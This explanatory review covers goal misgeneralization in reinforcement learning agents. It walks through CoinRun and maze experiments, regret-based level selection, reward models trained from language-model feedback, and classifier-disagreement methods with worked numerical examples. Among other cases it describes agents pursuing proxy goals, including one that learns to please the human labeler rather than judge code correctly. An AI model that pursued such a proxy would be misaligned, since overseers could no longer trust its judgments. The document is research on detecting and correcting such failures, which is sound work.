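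Elliott and colleagues tested the theory in a small grid world. The cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and at a random location in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability. Later it headed for the top left region, passing through the cheese where it could, and finally it went straight to the cheese. At each transition, regret fell sharply and estimated complexity rose. The proxy goal was temporary in this experiment because most episodes penalized it.

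Research on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labeled examples, supports the same conclusion. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest combined description of a rule and of the data given that rule. In their account, more data can rule out trivial shortcuts, because describing the errors a shortcut makes takes too much space. But more data can also lead a network to adopt complex but unreliable cues, so it does not always make the network more robust.

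It is still unclear whether these theories explain the CoinRun case, because the idealized learner is only a partial model of deep reinforcement learning and Langosco's team did not measure how complex either goal is, moving right or going for the coin.

What counts as simple also depends on the network. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) build on evidence that the preference for simple functions comes from the ReLU, a common network component that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. They used training to find replacements for the ReLU that favor more complex functions. These replacements did better on several kinds of task, including some where networks tend to learn shortcuts. On image tasks, the best replacements were almost identical to standard components.

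Giving agents a more human-like starting point has had limited success. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports tests of agents on simplified versions of Atari games. Some agents received a list of objects with their positions, colors and sizes instead of raw pixels. This helped, but their scores still dropped sharply on most tasks with altered gameplay. A drop in score could mean either that an agent had the wrong goal or that it had lost its skills.

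Brown and Young measured how readily networks pick up particular features. From the choices of 298 maze agents, they estimated a table $M$ of how strongly training on one feature makes an agent value another. For an agent that starts with no preferences, their model implies

$$\frac{\text{value of a new object}}{\text{value of the training target}} = \frac{\phi'^{\top} M \phi}{\phi^{\top} M \phi}$$

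where $\phi$ lists the color and shape of the target and $\phi'$ those of the new object. With their estimates, an agent trained to reach a red cross should value a blue cross at about 63% of the target's value and a red diamond at about 29%.

The estimated strength is 8.9 for the cross shape, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond shape and 1.6 for black, which is also the color of the maze walls. Shape tends to outweigh color, but there are exceptions, such as an agent trained on a red diamond that strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Brown and Young used one type of network, so these strengths may not hold for others. They also used one seed per agent, so they did not measure how much the strengths would change on retraining.

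An agent's training history also affects what it values. When Brown and Young trained the red-diamond agent to reach a red cross, it came to value red even more but learned to value the cross shape much less than an agent trained on the red cross from the start. Red was already enough to find the new target, so the agent had little pressure to learn its shape. In 87.7% of the clear-cut pairings it was fitted to, the full model correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. A version that used only the latest target was correct in 77.3%, and one that used all the targets but ignored their order was correct in 87.1%.

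## Remedies that change what the agent is trained on

The simplest remedy for goal misgeneralization is to include training levels where pursuing the proxy goal loses reward. Langosco and colleagues tested this in CoinRun by training several agents, each with the coin placed randomly in a different share of levels. They then placed the coin randomly in every test level and counted how often each agent missed it but still reached the end. Agents trained with random coins in just 2% of levels made this mistake much less often than agents trained with the coin always at the end, and larger shares reduced it further.

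If these agents had the team's usual 100,000 training levels, 2% is about 2,000 levels. That was enough, even though an agent that ignored the coin would have lost at most 2% of the reward. Once an agent reaches the coin on nearly all the ordinary levels, it can improve only on the others, so those levels probably have a disproportionate influence on the later stages of training.

In Maze, Langosco's team trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region at the top right, and varied the region's size from 1 (the corner itself) to 16. At test the cheese could be anywhere. Agents did better as the training region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Even in a small region the cheese is usually not on the corner square, so the proxy is often wrong, but only slightly, because an agent that goes to the corner ends up close to the cheese.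 The effect of a training level therefore seems to depend on how much following the proxy hurts the agent's performance there.

### Expected return and expected regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues worked out when an agent can score almost perfectly in training while pursuing a proxy goal, and what kind of training would rule this out. They write $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$ under the intended goal $R$. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. It is $C$-distinguishing if at least one policy optimal for the proxy goal has a return more than $C$ below the best possible under the intended goal.

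A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, because the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese. If the cheese is elsewhere, the maze is usually distinguishing, because an agent can go to the corner and stay there until time runs out. Exceptions include mazes where walls cut off the cheese completely. Every policy scores zero in those mazes, so they provide no evidence against the proxy.

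Standard training optimizes expected return over a fixed distribution of levels. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and 1% of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that always pursues the proxy does as well as possible on the other 99%, so its average return is at most 0.01 below the optimum, however badly it does on the distinguishing levels. Now suppose every level at deployment is distinguishing, and a perfect agent would earn 1 on each. If the proxy-seeking agent earns 0.05 by occasionally running into the cheese, its return is 0.95 below the optimum.

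The first theorem in the paper generalizes this example. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ the share at deployment, and suppose that training may stop at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best expected return. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, there is a policy $\pi$ that is optimal for the proxy goal at deployment and satisfies

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{train}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{train}}) - \varepsilon$$

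$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{deploy}}) < \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{deploy}}) - \beta C$$

where $\Lambda^{\text{train}}$ and $\Lambda^{\text{deploy}}$ are the two distributions of levels. In words, training could accept a policy that does very badly later. The theorem does not show that it will, since it leaves out inductive biases.

The alternative is to train for low regret on the worst possible levels. The expected regret of a policy is the gap between its return and the best return available on the same level:

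$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

An imaginary adversary looks at each policy and picks the distribution of levels, $\Lambda$, on which its average regret is highest. The minimax expected regret objective is to find the policy for which this worst case is smallest:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\Lambda} G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$$

The adversary would pick only distinguishing levels against the proxy-seeker in the example. The agent's regret would then be 0.95 instead of about 0.01, so it would no longer appear nearly optimal.

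The second theorem is that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best expected return at deployment. A policy that can see the whole level could act optimally on every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any distribution the adversary could pick, including the deployment distribution. This bound does not depend on the share of distinguishing levels in training. Conversely, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best expected return on every distribution is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum.

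This guarantee covers only levels available to the adversary. If the adversary's choice falls short of the highest regret by up to $\eta$, the bound weakens to $\varepsilon + \eta$.

The case is more awkward when the agent cannot see everything that matters. Suppose two mazes look identical to the agent but have the cheese at opposite ends. No policy can do well in both, so some regret is unavoidable, and an adversary may keep picking such mazes. The agent then has no incentive to reduce its regret on other levels below that amount. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) showed in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that learning can stagnate in this way, and they proposed a refined objective. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that this objective would also repair their own guarantee.

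An adversary that looked for low returns would not work, because the lowest returns come from unsolvable levels. When Abdel Sadek's team tried this, unsolvable mazes made up around 80% of the adversary's collection in most runs where the cheese was usually in the corner, compared with about 18% of the mazes that the generator ordinarily produced. The agents didn't learn to play any kind of level well. An adversary that looks for high regret avoids this problem because an unsolvable level has zero regret.

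### How an adversary selects levels

Searching all possible distributions of levels is impractical, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two methods that approximate the adversary. Both are forms of unsupervised environment design, which adapts the training levels to the agent as it learns. They compared these methods with domain randomization, which trains the agent on new random levels from a fixed distribution.

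The simpler method, robust prioritized level replay (PLR⊥), keeps a buffer of 4,096 levels. In about two thirds of its cycles, it generates new levels from the ordinary training distribution, runs the agent on them without updating it, and estimates the regret on each. Levels with high regret replace those with lower regret in the buffer. In the remaining cycles, it draws levels from the buffer, mostly ones with high regret, trains the agent on them with PPO, and updates their regret estimates. As the agent masters a level, its regret on that level falls, and levels with higher regret replace it.

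PLR⊥ can replay a rare level many times, but only after the generator has produced it. The other method, ACCEL, can also create variations of levels. After each training cycle, it copies the levels it just used, makes 12 small random edits to each copy, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and estimates the regret on the edited levels. It can therefore turn one distinguishing level into many. In the main experiments, the edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one because they excluded changes such as moving the cheese.

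Both methods depend on knowing the regret, which requires knowing the best possible return. In one set of runs, the team calculated this return exactly with an algorithm that finds the shortest routes through each maze. Few real tasks allow this, so in another set they instead used the highest return the agent had achieved on each level.

Suppose the cheese is 20 steps away and the agent always goes to the corner instead. With a discount factor of 0.999, the best possible return is $0.999^{19} \approx 0.98$, which is also the agent's exact regret. If the agent once took the shortest route to the cheese, the regret estimated from its best past return will be about the same. If it has never reached the cheese on that level, its best past return is 0, so the estimated regret is also 0 and the level looks useless for training, even though the agent always fails on it.

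### Results in three grid worlds

The team built three 13-by-13 maze environments. In Cheese in the Corner, the proxy goal is the top left corner. In Cheese on a Dish, the proxy goal is the dish, and the cheese and dish are on the same random square in ordinary levels but usually on different squares in distinguishing levels. In Keys and Chests, ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1, with extra runs at 0 and 1. They then tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels.

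Domain randomization failed when distinguishing levels were rare. In Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, agents misgeneralized until about 10% of training levels were distinguishing, while in Cheese on a Dish 1% was enough to prevent it. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold. The agents that failed had kept their skills, since they still did well on ordinary levels and were good at reaching the corner or the dish on distinguishing ones.

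Methods that selected levels by regret usually needed a much smaller share of distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based version generalized as intended at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three environments at every share above zero, even when only one generated level in 100,000 was distinguishing. Its adversary picked such levels far more often than they occurred in the training distribution. PLR⊥ with estimated regret was the least robust of the regret-based methods overall. Each method became less reliable as distinguishing levels became rarer.

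When the generator produced no distinguishing levels, these adversaries had none to amplify. The team then ran a version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese anywhere or swap the numbers of keys and chests. This version prevented misgeneralization even when the generator produced no distinguishing levels. However, it had help finding such levels, because the researchers had given it an edit that readily produces them.

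The regret-based methods also needed about twice as much computing time, since the agent has to play levels just to evaluate them. When domain randomization ran for longer in Cheese on a Dish, agents trained with a share of 0.1% gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization helped less than most regret-based methods did within 200 million.

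The design of the input also affected robustness. The network received the dish's position in six separate channels and the cheese's in only one, to make the dish easier to learn. With one channel for each, all the methods, including domain randomization, were fairly robust. Extra dish channels made domain randomization much less robust but had little effect on the regret-based methods, which suggests that training on the right levels can overcome a bias toward the proxy.

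Some agents that did well on average still failed when the cheese was in certain positions. The team tested one agent from each training setup in 122 copies of the same maze that differed only in the position of the cheese. Agents trained with more advanced methods succeeded at more positions, but some of them still failed at others. In another test, the distinguishing training levels had the cheese only within a limited region around the corner. Domain randomization scored low whatever the size of the region, whereas the regret-based methods sometimes produced agents that could find cheese anywhere.

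### When the regret estimate is wrong

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL worked with exact regret, but with estimated regret it did worse than domain randomization. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute this to the estimate. Chests are scarce on the distinguishing levels, so an agent that spends its time collecting keys is unlikely to achieve a high return there by chance. Its best past return therefore stays low, which keeps its estimated regret low too. As a result, the adversary did not prioritize these levels, and ACCEL seems to have made the problem worse by multiplying the levels it selected instead.

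This is a serious weakness, because the estimate is least reliable when the agent ignores the intended goal most consistently. Research on better estimates usually aims to find harder levels, not to correct a proxy goal. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) studies mazes in which a locked door occasionally blocks the way and the agent must first fetch a key. Mazes that require the key are rare among random ones but much harder. An estimate based on the best past return tends to miss them, because it needs at least one successful attempt.

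Their alternative uses the critic's predictions to measure how far the agent's prospects fall below the critic's highest estimate during an attempt, so a level can score highly even if the attempt fails. It outperformed the older estimates in their tests. An agent that reaches an empty corner where the critic predicted cheese might produce such a drop. But critics can also overestimate the agent's prospects on impossible levels, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. That rule would also discard a distinguishing level on which a proxy-seeker has always failed.

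*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by learnability instead of estimating regret. A level's learnability score is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate on that level, so it peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. A level where the agent reaches the intended goal by accident on 2% of its attempts scores about 0.02, the same as a level it solves 98% of the time. Selecting by learnability could therefore pass over the levels where a proxy-seeking agent fails most. Abdel Sadek and colleagues thought such methods might still help if they led to more training on distinguishing levels, but in 2025 they knew of no tests of this.

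### Feedback from a language model

A designer may be able to create new levels but have no reward function that works in them. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, asked whether a language model's judgments could be used instead. They used Procgen's Maze and, during training, placed the cheese in a top-right region of size 1 to 10.

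The researchers first trained an agent for 50 million steps with the ordinary reward. They then gave GPT-4 Turbo written descriptions of the mazes and the agent's routes, and asked how the goal might fail to carry over to other settings. In 80% of the queries, the answer included the possibility that the agent might be confusing the cheese with its location. The researchers then created mazes with the cheese placed anywhere, recorded 158 of the agent's attempts, and formed 1,800 pairs from them. They used GPT-4 to judge which attempt in each pair was better. It chose the second attempt shown more often than the first (56% against 43%), so they asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the answers.

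From these preferences they trained a reward model, a network that learns to give higher scores to the kind of behavior GPT-4 preferred. The agent then resumed training for another 25 million steps, still only in the original mazes, with the reward model in place of the ordinary reward. The reward model had learned to penalize going to the corner when the cheese was somewhere else, and this penalty could still apply in the original mazes if the cheese was not exactly in the corner.

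This improved performance with randomly placed cheese for seven of the ten region sizes and made no real difference for the other three. The gain was greatest at size 4. There was no gain at size 1, and a better judge would not have helped, because a reward model has nothing to penalize when the cheese is always in the corner. Mixing the new reward equally with the old one gave no benefit for regions smaller than 4.

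GPT-4 correctly judged whether a route reached the cheese 77% of the time, in a test where half of the routes did, but solved only 10% of the mazes itself. Nait El Barj and Sautory conclude that a model can supervise a task it cannot do. The evidence for this is modest. They describe one agent for each method, so some of the differences between region sizes may come from the random seed. GPT-4 also listed many possible problems, such as moving walls and larger mazes, but the researchers followed up only the one they already knew about. Someone who did not know the proxy would have had to investigate the whole list.

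Their agent had already learned a proxy when the correction began, and there is some reason to correct earlier. In Brown and Young's maze experiments, agents that learned a second target kept some attraction to the features of the first. A possible explanation comes from the model they fitted to these agents, in which training on a new target changes the agent's values only until that target is attractive enough and leaves the other values roughly unchanged. A correction that the agent can satisfy without giving up the proxy may therefore leave the proxy in place. However, their new targets did not specifically penalize the old ones, so levels that do might work better even late in training.

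### Producing the levels and rewarding them

All these remedies require someone to produce situations in which the proxy and the intended goal diverge. The regret-based methods relax this requirement because nobody has to know what the proxy is or which levels distinguish it from the intended goal. The generator or the edits only have to be able to produce those levels. This is easy to arrange in a maze program. For more complex tasks, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to simulators and to learned models that generate environments. *COvolve* (2026) similarly uses language models to generate both the environments and the policies in a competitive game. Such a system could produce situations that its designers had not thought of, but these would not necessarily expose a proxy goal.

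Abdel Sadek and colleagues are optimistic that the approach will improve as AI does, because a more capable AI adversary should be better at finding or constructing rare situations with high regret. Training would still require correct rewards in those situations. They assume a reliable reward on distinguishing levels in their theorems and experiments, and acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. Another family of remedies trains classifiers to disagree, which requires examples of the new situations but no rewards for them.

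The assumption is hardest to meet when the proxy goal is to please whoever provides the reward. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to judge code from an engineer's labels. Only code that the engineer misjudges can separate the goal of judging correctly from the goal of pleasing the engineer. On that code, the engineer would reward the wrong answer, so an agent that judged correctly would have high regret. An adversary that relied on these labels would seek out such cases and train the agent to repeat the engineer's mistakes.

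## How classifiers are trained to disagree about the goal

When the training rewards fit several goals, one remedy is to train a separate classifier for each goal instead of letting the network's inductive biases determine which one it learns. A person can then pick the intended goal, or an agent can take all of them into account.

### Rewards as labels

Because CoinRun rewards only reaching the coin, learning its reward function is a classification problem. Each training frame is labeled 1 if the agent earned the reward there and 0 otherwise, and a classifier learns to predict the label from the image. A classifier that fits all the labels is a reward hypothesis, a learned guess at the reward function. It can also score frames from levels where no rewards are available.

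In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) built each example from the last two images and a gray bar whose shade encoded the agent's action, because a still image does not show how the character is moving. The labeled examples came from ordinary levels, and the unlabeled ones from the first 50 steps of play in 50 levels with the coin in a random place.

At least two concepts fit the labels: "at the coin" and "at the right-hand wall". In ordinary levels they are always both true or both false. The new levels add frames in which the character touches a coin far from the wall, or stands at the wall with the coin somewhere behind. These frames show where the two concepts differ, but not which one is right.

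Lee, Yao and Finn (2023) illustrate this in *Diversify and Disambiguate* with a classifier trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier that recognizes the animal and one that recognizes the background would disagree on a picture of a cow in the desert, even if the picture is unlabeled. Unlabeled images also make the search manageable, because we can compare classifiers' answers on a finite set of images instead of on every possible image.

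The mix rate is the share of unlabeled examples on which the candidate concepts disagree. If 10 frames out of 100 show the character at the coin or at the wall but not both, the mix rate is 0.1. Usually nobody knows the mix rate in advance, but every method in this family relies on an assumption about it.

### Why an ordinary ensemble may not help

An ensemble is several models, or several output heads on one network, trained on the same task. Normally its members differ only in their random initial weights and the order in which they see the data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found that these differences can be too small to prevent shared errors. They stacked pairs of pictures so that a handwritten 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 always appeared with a truck. Shuffling the digits among the images reduced the trained networks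 to chance accuracy, while shuffling the vehicles made no difference. The networks had ignored the vehicles completely, although the vehicles predicted the label almost as well as the digits did. In such cases, independently trained networks make the same errors, and combining them helps only when several features are equally simple.

Because the wall in CoinRun is large and the coin is small, ten ordinary classifiers might all learn to detect whether the agent is at the right-hand wall. They would then give the same answer on every new frame, even when it was wrong, and their agreement would look like confidence. Varying the random seed sometimes produces different proxies, as it did for the maze agents trained to reach a yellow line, but the CoinRun agents learned the same kind of proxy from every seed.

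Lee and colleagues found a different kind of similarity among independently trained models. In a toy problem with three inputs that each predicted the label, all the models relied on a roughly equal mix of the three rather than on a single input.

Disagreement training therefore adds a penalty for similarity. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, write the general objective for $K$ classifiers $h_1, \dots, h_K$ as

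$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathcal{L}_{\text{labeled}}(h_i) + \frac{\alpha}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} A_{\text{unlabeled}}(h_i, h_j)$$

The first sum makes every classifier fit the training labels. The term $A$ is high when two classifiers are too similar on the unlabeled examples, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The three methods below differ mainly in how they define $A$.

### DivDis: independent answers

It might seem enough to demand opposite answers on the new frames. Lee and colleagues point out that a classifier and its exact reverse disagree about everything while relying on the same feature. Their method, DivDis, instead trains several heads on one shared network and tries to make their answers statistically independent, so that knowing one head's answer does not help to predict another's. Mutual information measures how far two heads are from independence:

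$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}} = \sum_{a,b \in \{0,1\}} p(a,b)\, \ln \frac{p(a,b)}{p_1(a)\, p_2(b)}$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the share of unlabeled frames for which head 1 predicts $a$ and head 2 predicts $b$, while $p_1(a)$ and $p_2(b)$ are the shares for each head alone. In practice, the program estimates these shares by averaging the heads' probabilities over a batch of frames.

Suppose each head classifies half of the frames as rewarded. If the heads always agree, the mutual information is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If all four combinations of predictions are equally common, it is 0, the lowest possible value. If the heads always disagree, it is 0.69 again, since each head's prediction still determines the other's.

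A head could also reach zero by giving every unlabeled frame the same answer. To discourage this, Lee and colleagues add an optional penalty if a head's overall share of "rewarded" answers differs from an expected share, which they usually take from the labeled data.

DivDis therefore works best with a mix rate of 0.5, provided that both answers are equally common. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, derive the general value. If the two concepts are true in shares $q_1$ and $q_2$ of the unlabeled examples, the ideal mix rate is

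$$r^* = q_1(1-q_2) + (1-q_1)q_2$$

In ordinary play, few frames show the character at the coin or at the wall. If each concept were true in 5% of frames, the ideal mix rate would be 0.095, not 0.5.

### D-BAT: disagreement on every frame

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, ask for as much disagreement as possible. Their method, D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training), first trains one classifier in the usual way. It then holds that classifier fixed and trains another to fit the same labels while contradicting it on the unlabeled examples. If the two classifiers give a frame probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ of being rewarded, the penalty is

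$$A = -\ln\big(p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)p_2\big)$$

The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that two labels, one drawn independently from each prediction, differ. Predictions of 0.9 and 0.2 give a 0.74 probability of differing and a penalty of 0.30, while two predictions of 0.9 give a probability of 0.18 and a penalty of 1.71.

Maximal disagreement is justified by a worst-case argument. The original classifier's error on the new examples is unknown, but if the intended concept is among those that fit the training labels, the error can't exceed the largest disagreement between the classifier and any such concept. D-BAT searches for the concept that fits the training labels and disagrees most with the classifier on the new examples.

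Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a simple case. Color and shape both predict the label perfectly in training, the original classifier uses only color, and the color and shape of every unlabeled example predict different labels. The new classifier must then use shape. In CoinRun, if the original classifier detects the wall and every new frame shows the character at exactly one of the two places, the new one has to detect the coin.

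The proof thus assumes a mix rate of 1, far from what an agent would see in CoinRun. Most frames show the character running or jumping with neither the coin nor the end wall within reach, and both classifiers should output "not rewarded". If each gives such a frame a 0.01 probability of being rewarded, D-BAT's disagreement loss is 3.92, even though both classifiers are correct.

The team trained the classifiers one after the other because training them together was unstable, tended to produce more complex solutions, and could lose the simplest one. The simplest concept is worth keeping because, in general, nobody knows whether it is the wrong one. However, Daniels and colleagues note that if a network has no strong preference for either concept, the first classifier may learn a compromise between them, and a second classifier trained to contradict that compromise need not learn either concept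 cleanly.

*Agree to Disagree* also criticizes DivDis for treating two classifiers that always contradict each other as having no diversity, since their mutual information is maximal. In a test on points in a square, minimizing mutual information produced a wrong, diagonal boundary, while maximizing disagreement produced the right one. But the test used unlabeled points only from the two quarters of the square where the candidate concepts conflict, which makes the mix rate 1. Lee and colleagues had used all four quarters, which makes it 0.5, and there DivDis separated the concepts. Benoit and colleagues later proved for a similar problem that D-BAT recovers the intended concept at a mix rate of 1 and a sequential version of DivDis recovers it at 0.5. Which loss works better therefore depends on the data.

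### ACE: disagreement on selected frames

ACE, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, trains the heads to disagree only where they already differ most. Armstrong and colleagues called it proprietary in 2023 and did not describe its loss function, which Daniels and colleagues published in 2025.

For two heads there are two disagreement groups. In group (1, 0), head 1 answers "rewarded" and head 2 answers "not rewarded", and in group (0, 1) the answers are reversed. ACE first computes how likely each unlabeled frame $x$ is to belong to each group:

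$$P^{(1,0)}(x) = p_1(x)\,(1-p_2(x)), \qquad P^{(0,1)}(x) = (1-p_1(x))\,p_2(x)$$

The user chooses a lower bound $\bar r$ on the mix rate. By default ACE divides it equally between the groups, so from a batch of $N$ frames it selects the $k = \lfloor N\bar r/2 \rfloor$ most likely members of each group. It then treats the group's answers as if they were true labels for those frames. With equal weights on the groups, the loss is

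$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACE}} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in \text{top-}k\,(1,0)} \ln P^{(1,0)}(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in \text{top-}k\,(0,1)} \ln P^{(0,1)}(x)$$

The remaining frames contribute nothing, so the heads can agree on them. ACE repeats the selection for every batch. Most of the 2025 experiments used batches of 64 unlabeled examples, for which a bound of 0.5 gives 16 examples per group and a bound of 0.1 gives 3.

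Small initial differences between the heads thus grow large. Because the targets are fixed at 0 or 1 within each update, both heads can learn at the same time without the instability reported in the D-BAT paper. The fixed targets also push the heads toward confident answers, which tends to move their decision boundaries into regions with few examples. Daniels and colleagues hope that the boundaries of human concepts lie there too. If so, the heads should settle on something like "coin" and "wall" rather than a blend of the two.

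Early in training, the differences between the heads may be mostly noise. The team therefore raised the bound gradually from zero, so that the heads began with only the clearest cases.

### One update on eight frames

Suppose a batch contains eight unlabeled CoinRun frames and the lower bound is 0.5. Then $k = \lfloor 8 \times 0.5 / 2 \rfloor = 2$, so ACE selects two frames for each group. In this invented example, head 1 has begun to respond slightly more to coins, and head 2 slightly more to the wall.

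| Frame | What it shows | Head 1 | Head 2 | $P^{(1,0)}$ | $P^{(0,1)}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Touching a coin in mid-level | 0.9 | 0.2 | **0.72** | 0.02 |
| B | Touching a coin on a ledge | 0.6 | 0.3 | **0.42** | 0.12 |
| C | At the wall, coin far behind | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.06 | **0.56** |
| D | At the wall, no coin in view | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.03 | **0.63** |
| E | At the wall, touching the coin | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
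| F | Running on open ground | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| G | Jumping over lava | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| H | Just short of a coin | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

For frame A, the probability of group (1, 0) is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. ACE selects A and B for this group, and C and D for group (0, 1).

The loss on frame A is −ln 0.9 − ln 0.8, which equals −ln 0.72, or about 0.33. The predictions for frame B are less certain and give a loss of 0.87, so the average for the group is 0.60. In the other group, C has a loss of 0.58 and D has a loss of 0.46, for an average of 0.52. The two averages add up to a total loss of 1.12 on the unlabeled frames.

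Gradient descent moves head 1's answer for frame B from 0.6 toward 1 and head 2's from 0.3 toward 0. If we simplify by treating each answer as separately adjustable, one gradient step of size 1 on each answer's log-odds raises head 1's answer for B to 0.65, lowers head 2's to 0.27, and reduces the total loss from 1.12 to 0.99.

A real network can't adjust its answers one by one, because the same weights produce all of them. It must also keep fitting the labeled frames in the same update. Head 1 needs a rule that gives high probabilities to A and B, low ones to C and D, and correct answers on the ordinary levels. The rule "at the coin" meets these requirements, and "at the right-hand wall" meets those for head 2.

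On the same eight frames, D-BAT would penalize agreement everywhere, including a penalty of 1.71 on each of frames E and F, where the heads are right to agree. DivDis would do almost nothing, because the mutual information between the heads is already only about 0.003. Averaged over the frames, the heads' predictions look independent even though head 1 is uncertain about B and H, and nothing in the DivDis loss pushes it toward a confident prediction.

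### When the assumed mix rate is wrong

These eight frames have a true mix rate of 0.5, since the concepts disagree on A, B, C and D. If the user had set the lower bound to 1, ACE would have selected four frames per group. It would have put G, the jump over lava, in group (1, 0), which would have trained head 1 to treat the jump as rewarded. It would also have put B and H in both groups, giving them contradictory labels.

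Daniels and colleagues ask whether each method's loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that no other set of predictions can score better than the correct one. They prove that DivDis's loss is proper only when the concepts are independent on the unlabeled data, and D-BAT's only when the concepts always disagree there. ACE's loss is proper whenever the lower bound for each group is no higher than the group's true share.

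A larger example shows how far above the minimum the loss of a correct pair of heads can be. Suppose that out of 100 unlabeled frames, 40 show both concepts, 40 show neither, 10 show only the coin and 10 show only the wall. The mix rate is 0.2. One head detects the coin and the other detects the wall, and each always gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99. The table compares their loss with the lowest loss that any heads could get using only the probabilities 0.01 and 0.99.

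| Method | Mix rate it assumes | Loss of the correct pair | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0 |
| D-BAT | 1 | 3.14 | 0.02 |
| ACE, lower bound 0.2 | At least 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ACE, lower bound 0.5 | At least 0.5 | 5.55 | 0.04 |

The losses are on different scales, so only the comparison within each row matters. With DivDis, the coin head could reduce the loss to 0 by reversing its correct answers on 30 of the 80 frames where the concepts agree. With D-BAT, it would minimize the loss by reversing all 80. ACE also favors 30 false disagreements when its bound is too high.

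Training on the labeled data limits such reversals, because many of the frames concerned look like training frames. The strength of this limit depends on the weight $\alpha$. Pagliardini and colleagues used values from 1 down to one millionth, and they preferred small ones when the unlabeled data resembled the training data. A small weight in effect makes training rely less on the assumption.

A proper scoring rule can still fail to find the right concepts. Ordinary training is trivially proper because the correct pair fits the labels perfectly, but two copies of a wall detector fit them equally well. A very low bound in ACE has a similar weakness. With a bound of 0.02 in the example, the heads would have to disagree on only one frame in each direction, and the loss would not constrain them on the other 98. The user therefore wants the highest bound that does not exceed the true mix rate.

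Daniels and colleagues propose a way to find the true mix rate without labels from the new data. They train with several bounds and compare the loss on held-out examples. In theory, the loss stays about the same until the bound passes the true mix rate, and then it rises. The signal was very strong on artificial image sets and moderate on more realistic ones. But the method takes many training runs, and the team knew the true mix rates when it chose its cutoff for an acceptable loss, so the cutoff may not work on other data.

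The equal division between groups can be wrong even when the overall bound is right. For example, an agent that runs to the end and stays there until time runs out will produce far more frames at the wall than at a misplaced coin. For such cases, ACE has a variant that pools the groups and selects the $\lceil N\bar r \rceil$ most likely frame-group pairs overall.

### What disagreement leaves open

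Even a correct mix rate does not guarantee that the heads will learn the concepts we have in mind. A flexible network can fit the training labels and still give any of the 2⁸ = 256 possible sets of answers on eight new frames. Benoit and colleagues prove that for $n$ unlabeled examples there can be $2n - 1$ classifiers, or 15 for eight frames, where each pair disagrees on at least half of the examples but no classifier is right more than half the time, which is no better than random guessing.

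The methods are workable because networks are biased toward simple rules, a bias that also helps to produce proxy goals. If "at the wall" is the simplest rule that fits the labels and "at the coin" is among the next simplest, a head trained not to copy the wall detector has a good chance of learning to detect the coin. Pagliardini and colleagues describe their aim as finding a set of diverse but still simple hypotheses. The intended concept is not guaranteed to be among them, and the order of simplicity may differ between networks.

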